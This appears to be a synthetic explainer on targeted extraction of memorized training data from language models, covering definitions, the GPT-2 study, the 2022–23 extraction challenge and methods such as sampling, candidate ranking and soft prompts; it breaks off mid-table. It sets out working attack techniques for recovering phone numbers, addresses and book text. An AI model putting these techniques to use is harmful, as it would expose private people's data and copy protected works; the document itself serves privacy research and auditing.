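# Targeted extraction of memorized data from language models, and the ethics of researching it

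## How language models memorize text and how it is extracted

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, including news articles, novels, program code, people's addresses and some passwords. Models can store parts of this text and repeat them word for word, which researchers call memorization. Extraction means recovering memorized text by querying the model. An extraction attack is targeted when the person running it wants something chosen in advance, such as one person's phone number or the next page of a particular book.

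### Tokens and probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that this product rises for the text in the training collection. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the "optimal" solution to this task is to memorize which token comes after every prefix in the training set. Real models memorize far less than that, but Carlini and colleagues still recovered hundreds of exact training passages from OpenAI's model GPT-2. Many people had concluded that models memorized almost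 nothing because, on average, they predict unseen text almost as well as training text. That average can hide individual passages that a model has memorized.

Generating text requires a rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities; top-k sampling first discards all but the k most probable candidates. Extraction also depends on the kind of access a user has to the model. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box access, where users can download and inspect the model's parameters, from black-box access, where they can only send inputs and read outputs.

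### What counts as extractable

Most later work builds on the 2020 paper's definition. A string *s* is extractable from a model if, for some prefix *c*, *s* is the model's most likely continuation of *c* among all strings of the same length. Nobody can search every possible string, so researchers run greedy decoding and check whether it produces *s*.

This definition alone does not distinguish the spelling of a common word from a stranger's phone number. Carlini and colleagues therefore call a string k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and occurs in at most k training documents. (Eidetic memory is photographic memory.) Because k counts documents, a number that appears ten times on a single web page and nowhere else still has k = 1. Memorization is worrying when k is low, but not when the text is something like a standard software licence, which occurs in thousands of documents.

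This example uses invented numbers to show how the probabilities combine. Suppose one training document contains the sentence "Ona Velbrick leaves the studio key under the blue kettle every Thursday." The attacker supplies the prefix, up to "under the", and wants the model to produce the four-token suffix, "blue kettle every Thursday".

| Suffix token | Probability, given everything before it |
|---|---|
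| blue | 0.90 |
| kettle | 0.40 |
| every | 0.95 |
| Thursday | 0.95 |

The full suffix has probability 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.325. Suppose that after "blue" the model gives "doormat" a probability of 0.50. Greedy decoding then picks "doormat" instead of the memorized token and continues with "when" (0.30) and "she" (0.50). That four-token string has a probability of 0.0675. The target is the most likely four-token continuation, so it is extractable by the definition, but it fails the greedy test.

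An attacker can sample from a model repeatedly. If a suffix has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the kettle sentence, eight tries give a chance above 95%. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built a measure on this formula and found similar cases in real data. In one, the open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens but second for the next, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token there. Top-k sampling produced the complete 50-token suffix with probability 16.2%, or about once in six tries. That rate is high enough to extract a phone number or a card number, because an attacker can often check the candidates elsewhere.

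Exact matching undercounts extractable text as well. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differ from the target by a few tokens. This raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57% for the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages.

### With and without the training text

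In the kettle example, the attacker already had the first half of the sentence. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of memorization. Text is *discoverably* memorized if the model completes it when given the true prefix from the training data. It is *extractably* memorized if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. Discoverable memorization is a suitable measure for an audit by the developer, who has the training data.

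Earlier estimates of how much text models memorize were far higher than estimates of how much an attacker could extract without the training data. Given about 50 tokens of true prefix, many models completed roughly 1% of their training data, whereas the attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered about 0.00001%. Nasr and colleagues ran a similar attack on nine open models whose training sets are public. They prompted each model with five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training set for matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length because they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles written after the training sets, and they doubled the figure to be safe. Each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token training strings. Most of the gap between the earlier estimates therefore came from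 the difficulty of checking GPT-2's output, which the earlier researchers had done by hand with web searches.

### Membership inference and perplexity

Membership inference asks for less than extraction. The attacker already has a complete text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The simplest method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

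A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A model choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step would have a perplexity of 20. The kettle suffix has a perplexity of about 1.3. If a text's perplexity is unusually low, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data.

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, works much less well than early reports suggested. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training text and articles from after the start of 2023 as the comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench* that a simple word-counting classifier, with no access to any model, could tell the two groups apart better than the best attack on that benchmark. They built a cleaner test by taking a model partway through training and comparing random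 samples of the text already used and the text still to come. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six published attacks scored significantly better than 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Attacks that use much more compute do better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to learn how predictions change when a given text is left out of training. Their attacks beat chance, but scored below 0.7 under typical training conditions. They also found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as training data and how easily it could be extracted. A failed membership test is therefore only weak evidence that a text can't be extracted.

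### What raises memorization

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorization grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of three factors: the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and the length of the prefix. In a test set weighted towards repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of extractable sequences. Lengthening the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share that a model of 6 billion parameters completed from 33% to 65%. As a check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6%, against 40% for a model of similar size trained on the text, so general skill at prediction explains only a small part of the result.

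Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured memorization in 20 models from six families. Larger models memorized more within a family, but rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. More capable models did not necessarily have higher rates. OLMo 3 memorized a smaller share of its training text than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set.

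*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tests the causes of memorization directly, which comparisons between finished models cannot do because the model families differ in many ways at once. The researchers inserted passages, invented biographies and test questions into training data at random, with between 0 and 256 copies of each. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a collection of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Models did not retain passages inserted only in the first quarter of training, while insertion in the last quarter made more text extractable than spreading the copies throughout. Membership inference scores were close to chance for text included once and nearly perfect at 64 copies, which helps explain the method's mixed record.

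Recall also varies with position within a passage. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that recall was strongest near the start of repeated excerpts.

Larger models also memorize faster. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on random strings of 100 ones and zeros, which have no grammar or meaning. Capacity grew about linearly with the number of parameters, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Larger models needed fewer repetitions, and training on one set of strings helped models memorize the next set faster. After such training, the largest single-layer model memorized some strings after seeing them once. It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary text in large commercial models, but they count against the idea that only heavily repeated text is at risk.

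### Why output alone is not proof

A model can print a training passage without having memorized it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recognized in 2020 that such requests make any string "extractable" under their definition, so they used only short prefixes. Predictable text is harder to exclude. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of exact completions of text absent from the training data, including runs of calendar dates, the alphabet, and a list of US presidents with their terms of office.

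*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that extraction can be reliable evidence of memorization when it is measured against a baseline. Researchers should run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have memorized, and count only the excess over that baseline as memorization. The paper disagrees both with researchers who concluded that extraction is unreliable evidence and with studies that count every match as memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked an OLMo 2 chat model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It reproduced 70.1% of the first group and 70.6% of the second, so this procedure provides no evidence of memorization.

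For passages sampled from a larger population, the comparison becomes a statistical test. The researcher collects control passages that match the candidates in source, format and length, scores both groups by the probability of the suffix, and sets an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, and a candidate counts as memorized only if it scores higher. A candidate from outside the training data would score like another control, so it would exceed the threshold only about once in a thousand times.

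Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023 and 5,000 controls from 2024, after the training data ended. With greedy decoding and a 10-token suffix, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary predictability. With a 50-token suffix, it completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but this was stronger evidence of memorization because it completed just 0.04% of the controls.

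The test depends on its controls, and their dates are a weakness. A difference in dates spoiled the Wikipedia benchmark for membership inference. Articles from 2024 may describe events that no earlier text mentions, which would make them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization and set the threshold too low. Adjacent years are a much closer match than the six-year gap in that benchmark, but Cooper and colleagues state that the guarantee is only as good as the match. A new article that quotes old text can cause the opposite error by raising the threshold. A passage that scores below the threshold may also still be memorized.

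For single books they used a simpler version, with no certified error rate. They paired a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later one by the same author, removed quotations of older text from the later book, and used the highest score among its 50-token suffixes as the threshold. The thresholds fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

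A suffix with probability 10⁻²¹ may be memorized, but at a thousand queries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing it once by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that "extractable memorization" require both a score above the matched threshold and near-certain reproduction within a realistic number of queries. With a budget of 100,000 queries, the exactly extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3%.

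## What makes an extraction attack targeted

The 2020 attack on GPT-2 was untargeted because the researchers collected whatever memorized text the model produced, without deciding in advance what to extract. They still recovered private people's contact details, so untargeted attacks can also expose individuals.

### The untargeted attack on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave GPT-2 only the marker that opens a document. The output was repetitive, and several hundred samples reproduced the user guidelines of a single streaming site. For the second set, they raised the model's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and lowered it again over the first 20 tokens. This varied the openings but let the model continue a memorized passage once it had started one. For the third set, they began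 each sample with 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web.

They then had to find the memorized text among 600,000 samples, so they ranked each set of samples by six measures. The simplest was perplexity, which is low when GPT-2 predicts a text well. It can mislead when a sample repeats a phrase many times, because GPT-2 can easily predict the next repetition even if the text was never in its training data. Four other measures compared GPT-2's perplexity on a sample with a second value. Two of these used the perplexity of smaller versions of GPT-2, which should memorize less. Another used the sample's compressed size under zlib, a standard compression program. Repeated phrases compress well, so text that GPT-2 predicts well but zlib can't compress much is more likely to be memorized. The fourth used GPT-2's perplexity on a lower-case copy of the sample. The last of the six measures was the perplexity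 of the most predictable 50-token stretch in each sample.

For each of the 18 combinations of three sets and six measures, the researchers picked 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked samples, for 1,800 candidates in total. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI checked them all against the training data. About a third, 604, contained memorized text. The best combination, zlib with web openings, had a success rate of 67%, compared with 3% for perplexity with a raised temperature. GPT-2 had certainly memorized more, because nobody checked the other 598,200 samples.

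News was the largest category, with 109 samples, followed by log files and error reports, with 79. Licences and copyright notices accounted for 54 samples, and lists of things such as games or countries for another 54. Outside the news category, 46 samples named individuals. Contact details appeared in 32 samples, 16 for businesses and 16 for private people. The most sensitive result gave one person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address, which the researchers partly masked in print. Another sample contained the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document.

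Even without a target, the choice of ranking measure affected what the researchers found. Rankings by zlib turned up mostly common text and only one long random string, such as an identifier. Comparisons with smaller GPT-2 models turned up 13 and 10 such strings. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar effect in code-writing models. Perplexity and zlib favoured licence text, while a comparison between two models favoured working code. An attacker who wants secrets can therefore improve the odds by changing only the ranking measure.

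The study also found that memorized text is much easier to extract when the attacker knows the text that comes before it. Of the 273 memorized samples that began with web text, GPT-2 reproduced none reliably from the few tokens that had first produced them, but it reproduced nearly all when given the whole text leading up to the memorized part. Most later definitions of a targeted attack assume that the attacker has some of that preceding text.

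### Competing definitions

Carlini and colleagues mainly understood a targeted attack as one that someone could use against "specific users", and they chose not to develop one. In their suggestions for future work, they described targeting more broadly, as seeking specific content.

Yang and colleagues also declined to run targeted attacks, but they defined these as attempts "to extract specific types of memorization". By this definition, an attack that seeks passwords is targeted even if any stranger's password will do. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) describes such an attack. The researchers collected phrases that commonly come before phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, and used them as prompts. They generated 10,000 candidates this way, compared with 100,000 for their untargeted attack.

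The most common technical definition concerns neither people nor types of content. It comes from a contest, Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), and four of the eight organizers had worked on the GPT-2 study. Contestants received the first 50 tokens of a training passage and had to make the model GPT-Neo 1.3B supply the next 50. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, wrote this down formally. Given a prefix p from the training data and a model f, targeted extraction means generating the suffix

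s = arg max f(s′ | p), taken over all possible suffixes s′.

This is the 2020 definition of extractable text, except that the prefix is fixed and must come from the training data. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, a survey by Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), adopted the same distinction between untargeted attacks, in which the attacker looks for any memorized text, and targeted attacks, in which the attacker has a prefix and tries to recover its suffix.

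The organizers of the challenge gave two reasons for preferring targeted attacks. First, they are easy to score, because a suffix can be compared with one known answer, while checking an untargeted result means searching the whole training set, here the Pile, a public dataset of more than 800 gigabytes. Second, an attacker who can recover information on particular topics is more dangerous than one who recovers arbitrary text. That is true, but the challenge did not test whether attackers could target topics. The organizers selected its passages because GPT-Neo could reproduce them, regardless of topic. Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023), in *ETHICIST*, likewise justified their work by saying that attackers could recover specific types of data, and then measured success on passages from the same benchmark.

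The prefix definition also assumes that the attacker has the actual opening of a training example, which can be hard to get. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) relaxes this assumption slightly by allowing a prefix that the attacker only suspects is in the training data.

It is also unclear who has to choose the target. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, define extraction as a game between a challenger and an adversary:

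1. The challenger trains a model on a dataset.
2. The challenger picks a passage from that dataset, splits it into a prefix and a suffix, and hands over the prefix.
3. The adversary queries the model as often as is practical and guesses the suffix.
4. The adversary wins if the guess matches exactly.

The adversary in this game does not choose anything. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (2023), describes a targeted attack as finding out whether a given training sample can be extracted. Although the name sounds more alarming, this is the developer's audit from the previous section, which tests for discoverable memorization.

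Even the GPT-2 study contains an experiment that is targeted by the prefix definition. The researchers had found a web page that listed many links to the forum Reddit and that they knew was in the training data. They gave GPT-2 the opening that these links shared, drew 10,000 continuations and looked for the rest of each link. The largest version of the model produced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times on the page. Earlier in the paper, they had ruled out targeted attacks only in the sense of attacks on people.

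Usage has varied since. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses "targeted" for an attack on one chosen record that the attacker has never had access to. The attacker adds text to the training data that is designed to make the model predict the chosen record well and similar alternatives badly. This makes the model more likely to memorize the record, and extraction succeeded in up to 100% of attempts on language models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, groups extraction attacks by the attacker's access to the model and ability to manipulate it, rather than by whether they are targeted.

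### Four kinds of target

These definitions mix what the attacker wants with what the attacker already knows. It is clearer to sort attacks by what the attacker wants, and then ask what each kind requires. Four kinds of target cover the attacks in this literature.

| Target | What the attacker knows at the start | What the attacker seeks | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage | Its opening words | The words that follow | The writer, and anyone the passage describes |
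| A person | A name, and perhaps an employer or a town | A phone number, an address or another private detail | That person, and people who live or work with them |
| A category of secret | What such secrets look like and what usually surrounds them | Any genuine example | The owner of the account, and people whose data it protects |
| A work | The title and author, and often some of the text | As much of the text as possible | The author and publisher |

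The kettle sentence from the previous section is a passage. Few people have the opening of a private document without its ending, apart from someone with a torn letter or a cut-off email. Researchers and the model's developer are the people most likely to have the opening of a public text, and they usually have the ending too.

An attacker interested in Ona Velbrick, the person named in the kettle sentence, may never have seen that sentence. Knowing only the name, the attacker has to guess how a training document might have introduced the detail. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) sorts attacks on personal data by how much the attacker knows. In *extraction*, the attacker has no knowledge of the training data. In *reconstruction*, the attacker knows the text around a missing detail. In *inference*, the attacker also has a list of candidates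 for that detail.

A list of candidates makes the task much easier. Greedy decoding missed the true ending of the kettle sentence, but an attacker who already had both that ending and the "doormat" one could pick the right one just by comparing their probabilities, without having the model generate any text.

An attacker who targets a category of secret doesn't care whose secret it is. An access key for an online service, for example, has a recognizable format, and program code tends to introduce it in predictable ways, so the attacker needs no names. The difficulty is telling real secrets from invented ones. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) sent 5,000 prompts to GPT-Neo 1.3B in an experiment with email addresses. An average run produced 1,632 distinct strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 matched the real addresses they could check. The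 27 leaves out real addresses from other parts of the training data, but most of the strings were probably made up.

Unlike the other targets, a work is usually not secret. Anyone can buy a novel, and the harm lies in copying it without permission. The attacker also needs far more text, so one wrong token early can make the whole attempt fail. Extracting some works harms nobody. For example, the researchers who attacked GPT-2 extracted the complete text of several standard licences, which are meant to be copied.

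One attack can target both a passage and a person. Yu and colleagues illustrate the prefix definition with a sentence that introduces someone's phone number and ends with the number. The attacker tries to complete the sentence, but the person whose number it is bears the risk.

### Hard cases

Suppose someone generates text from a model without any prompt and then searches the output for phone numbers. This is untargeted by the prefix definition, because the attacker supplied no prefix, and by the specific-users definition, because the attacker had nobody in mind. Under the definition that Yang and colleagues use, the answer depends on when the attacker decided to look for phone numbers. If that was the plan from the start, the target is a category of secret, and the search is the last step of the attack. The GPT-2 researchers sorted their samples into categories after finding them, so their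 study is still untargeted under this definition. A company monitoring the queries could not tell whether the search was planned, and anyone whose number came up would be equally exposed either way.

Prompts can also favour one type of content without containing any real text. Makhlouf and colleagues compared three styles of prompt on seven open models trained on the Pile, which includes emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages a regulator made public. One style was an email header with every field left blank. Another consisted of sentences that lead up to an email address or phone number, which the researchers label "targeted". The third was the first twelve words of a real Enron email. These are the average numbers of real Enron email addresses and phone numbers that GPT-J 6B produced per run of 5,000 prompts:

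| Prompt | The researchers' label | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank email header | Format only | 374 | 76 |
| Sentence leading up to a contact detail | Targeted | 114 | 59 |
| Opening of a real email | Real text | 413 | 180 |

The prompts labelled "targeted" recovered the least. Under the prefix definition, only the prompts that use the openings of real emails would count as targeted. If targeting means seeking a type of content, all three prompt styles count, because the researchers looked for email addresses and phone numbers with each of them. The blank header probably works because it resembles the beginning of thousands of training emails, so it acts as a generic prefix.

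An attacker can't use the blank header to select a person. Across all the runs, the researchers recovered 26.9% of the email addresses that occurred at least 50 times in the training data, and 0.2% of those that occurred once. An attacker collecting addresses in bulk gets the ones that the model memorized best, but one who wants Ona Velbrick's address gains little from 374 others. A high count in this experiment is therefore little evidence of the risk to any one person whose address is rare.

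People can also direct such queries at themselves. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows users what a model associates with their name. In studies with 303 residents of the European Union, OpenAI's model GPT-4o produced 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. The queries target a named individual, which is the most worrying form of targeting in the GPT-2 study, but here that person has consented and sees the answer. The same queries would be an intrusion if a stranger typed in the name, yet none of the definitions mentions consent.

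Not every correct answer in such an audit is extraction, either. A model can often guess a person's gender from a first name, and it may guess their languages from a surname. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their results could reflect memorized facts, plausible inference or arbitrary output. An inferred detail can still be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the model memorized a document about that person.

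When researchers plant a secret, they know the target completely, and the secret isn't about any real person. For its experiments on the Enron emails, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) used emails of about 100 words that a language model had written in the style of a large energy company around the year 2000, with unusual details to make each one unique. Trying to complete one of these emails from its opening would be targeted under the prefix definition but would reveal nobody's data. The same paper also uses real Enron emails as canaries, so calling a text a "canary" doesn't guarantee that it is free of real people's data.

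An untargeted attack can also become targeted partway through. In one untargeted sample from GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues noticed a piece of source code from a public repository. They fed the sample back to the model, continued generating, and recovered the entire 1,450-line file. This second step was targeted because it sought the rest of a known passage. Yang and colleagues routinely did the same, using the memorized text that their code model produced most often as a new prompt. Researchers who promise to run only untargeted attacks therefore have to say what they will do once something interesting appears.

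Benchmarks show most clearly that a targeted attack need not be harmful. Al-Kaswan and colleagues built one from public Python files on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept files with at least five copies, cut out stretches of 150 tokens, and checked whether a code model could complete the last 50 tokens from the first 100. From the stretches that passed, they selected 1,000 and withheld the first 50 tokens of each to make the task harder. Every item is a targeted attack by their definition, but the researchers already have every answer, so they learn about the model from a success without gaining any code they lacked.

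The benchmark from the 2022 challenge consists of real text from the Pile, so its passages can contain personal information. Zhang and colleagues illustrated their method with an email that GPT-Neo 1.3B had completed, and they masked a name, an email address and several phone and fax numbers in the suffix. A benchmark of invented text or standard licences would avoid this problem.

Yang and colleagues found more dangerous material without running a targeted attack. They drew 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, an open model that writes Python, prompting it with only the marker that starts a text. The outputs contained more than 40,000 distinct pieces of memorized code. One piece included a device's public network address, with a username and password for logging in.

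## Recovering the rest of a known passage

A language model will continue any opening text, whether or not it has memorized the source document. An attacker who has the prefix of a training passage must therefore get the model to produce the true suffix and distinguish it from plausible inventions. Most attacks generate several candidate suffixes, then choose one and give it a confidence score. The score matters most when the attacker has many prefixes and needs to know which of the chosen suffixes to trust.

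### Generating candidates and choosing one

Greedy decoding yields only one candidate, so many attackers sample instead. Unrestricted sampling picks improbable tokens too often, and one wrong token in 50 ruins an exact match. Nucleus sampling reduces this risk by drawing, at each step, only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. Beam search extends several partial suffixes at once and keeps the ones with the highest overall probability.

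The obvious way to choose is by likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole suffix. This works fairly well among candidates for one prefix. It is a poor guide to which of two prefixes has the more trustworthy answer, because text made of common words tends to get a higher probability than text full of rare ones, memorized or not. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each candidate only with the others for the same prefix, and also count how often it comes up:

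confidence of candidate i = (rᵢ × Pᵢ) / Σ (rⱼ × Pⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is the candidate's likelihood, rᵢ is the number of samples in which it appeared, and the sum covers all the distinct candidates.

Suppose a training document contains the invented sentence "The Harrowmere bell ringers practise every Tuesday behind the old salt barn." The attacker supplies the prefix, up to "every", and draws 100 samples with a nucleus threshold of 0.7. Three candidates appear:

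| Candidate suffix | Likelihood | Times sampled | Likelihood × times | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday behind the old salt barn | 0.122 | 60 | 7.29 | 65% |
| Sunday morning in the village church | 0.152 | 20 | 3.04 | 27% |
| Tuesday behind the old salt works | 0.041 | 20 | 0.81 | 7% |

Likelihood alone picks the village church, which is wrong. The calibrated score picks the salt barn.

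The two differ because of where the uncertainty lies. The model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.64 and "Sunday" 0.16. After "Sunday", each remaining token has a probability of 0.99, as in a stock phrase. After "Tuesday", the next four tokens have 0.75 each, and then "barn" has 0.60 against 0.20 for "works". These middling values lower the likelihood of the true suffix, but they matter much less under nucleus sampling, because a token with a probability above 0.7 fills the nucleus by itself and becomes certain. Renormalizing within the nucleus also raises "Tuesday" to 0.80 and "barn" to 0.75, so the true suffix appears in 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of samples.

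Zhang and colleagues show a real case of this pattern, in which the correct suffix had a lower likelihood than an incorrect one but came up 74 times. The correct suffix's least probable token had a probability of about 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the incorrect suffix's.

### The 2023 challenge

Researchers compared most of these methods on the benchmark from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, which Google Research announced in August 2022 and concluded in January 2023. The organizers chose 20,000 passages from the Pile, each made up of a 50-token prefix and the 50-token suffix that GPT-Neo 1.3B had to produce from it. They included only passages whose suffix GPT-Neo produced exactly when given enough of the preceding text, which could be more than the 50 tokens that contestants received. Each prefix also had to have only one continuation in the Pile, so that there was a single right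 answer.

Contestants listed their guesses in order of confidence, and scoring stopped at the 100th wrong one. This rewarded attacks that ranked correct guesses above wrong ones. The attacks had 24 hours to run and could not query other models trained on the Pile, since larger ones memorize more. Anyone could have cheated by looking up the prefixes in the Pile. The organizers offered no prize and asked ranked teams to submit their code before releasing the test prefixes.

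The first condition makes success rates far higher than they would be for random text, because it removes nearly all the passages on which an attack would fail. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports that the top-ranked suffix from the open model Pythia 2.8B was correct for 56.0% of benchmark prefixes, even though the organizers had selected the passages using GPT-Neo. With prefixes and suffixes of the same length, Hayes and colleagues found that greedy decoding from Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails. The two tests also differ in decoding and type of text, but no decoding method tried on the benchmark comes close to accounting for a fortyfold difference. A score of 60% on the benchmark means that an attack recovered 60% of passages already known to be recoverable with enough context.

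### More correct suffixes, and better recognition

Yu and colleagues tested about a dozen changes to the basic procedure, and some simple ones helped a lot. Lowering the temperature to 0.3, which makes probable tokens even more probable, raised the share of prefixes with a correct top-ranked suffix from 37.0% to 48.9%. Beam search that kept two partial suffixes instead of one raised it to 50.6%, and keeping more than two added less than a percentage point. Penalizing repeated tokens, a common way to make generated text less monotonous, barely helped even at its best setting.

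The largest gain came from varying the context. The researchers predicted each token four times, once from the full context and once each with the first one, two or three tokens missing, and averaged the results. In a test with a weaker baseline, this raised the share of correct suffixes from 19.5% to 47.4%. Developers often cut documents at arbitrary points to fit them into training sequences, so varying the start of the context may better match the conditions of training. It also makes a single wrong token less likely to cause errors in the tokens after it. The gains from different techniques were not additive. Rewarding suffixes that contained tokens predicted with very high confidence helped by itself, but adding it to the combined contexts lowered the share slightly, to 46.8%.

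A further limit is that an attacker can extract more true suffixes without being able to tell them from false ones. Yu and colleagues used an automatic search to tune five sampling settings together, which raised the share of correct top-ranked suffixes from 37.0% to 49.4%, a gain of over a hundred across 1,000 prefixes. But their figures imply that the contest's own measure, the number of correct answers before the 100th error, rose only from about 326 to about 327.

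Al-Kaswan and colleagues put more work into recognizing which candidate was correct. They generated 100 candidates per prefix with contrastive search, which chooses among the most probable tokens while penalizing similarity to the text so far. The candidates included the true suffix for 69% of prefixes in a trial of 100, and for 66.9% of the 1,000 test prefixes. When they kept only the most likely candidate for each test prefix, it was correct 49.8% of the time. They then trained a classifier on 14,000 passages with known answers to predict whether the remaining candidate was correct. The candidate's likelihood was by far the classifier's most useful input.

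Ranking candidates by the classifier's confidence, the attack found 405 true suffixes for 1,000 prefixes before its 100th wrong answer, compared with 301 for the baseline. This is a recall of 0.405 at a 10% false positive rate, against 0.301 for the baseline. The rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of prefixes, rather than the usual share of all wrong candidates that a test accepts. On the organizers' separate validation set, the attack found 413 true suffixes.

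### Learned soft prompts

Those attacks give the model the prefix alone, whereas Ethicist, a method developed by Zhang and colleagues, puts a soft prompt in front of it. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of such vectors that need not correspond to any words. Zhang and colleagues tuned the values of 100 vectors to make the true suffixes of 12,600 known passages more probable, without changing the model's parameters. They then put the same soft prompt in front of prefixes from a separate set of test passages, so it could not simply contain the answers. Tuning the soft prompt requires white-box access to the model.

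The usual objective for this tuning is to reduce the average loss, where a token's loss is −log of its probability. A good average can hide one very improbable token. Take an invented suffix with 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.02, and another with all 50 tokens at 0.91. The first has the higher likelihood, 0.012 against 0.009. With a nucleus threshold of 0.7, however, the second would appear in every sample, while the first would almost never appear, because the improbable token would normally fall outside the nucleus. Ethicist therefore gives extra weight to the worst tokens:

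total loss = average loss over all suffix tokens + 0.7 × average loss over the five worst tokens

Zhang and colleagues call the second term a smoothing loss because it evens out the losses across the suffix. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, Ethicist recovered the true suffix for 62.8% of 1,000 test prefixes, compared with 51.3% for ranking ordinary samples by perplexity. Most of that gain came from the soft prompt, which reached 60.8% without the smoothing loss or the calibrated score. The calibrated score mainly helped identify which answers were correct. Without it, recovery fell only to 62.3%, but the number of correct answers before the 100th error fell from 538 to 475.

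The "calibrated" confidence score overstates how often predictions are correct. Predictions with a calibrated confidence of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Here, correct predictions had an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.67, for an overall average of about 0.85, but the method was right 63% of the time. The formula makes overconfidence likely because it compares only the suffixes that were sampled. If all 100 samples give the same wrong suffix, that suffix gets a confidence of 100%. The score is still useful for ranking answers.

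The table compares the three methods on one scale. Each group used 1,000 test prefixes from the benchmark, but the groups split the data differently, so small gaps between their results mean little.

| Method | Correct top-ranked suffixes | Correct before the 100th error |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, combined contexts | 474 | about 346 |
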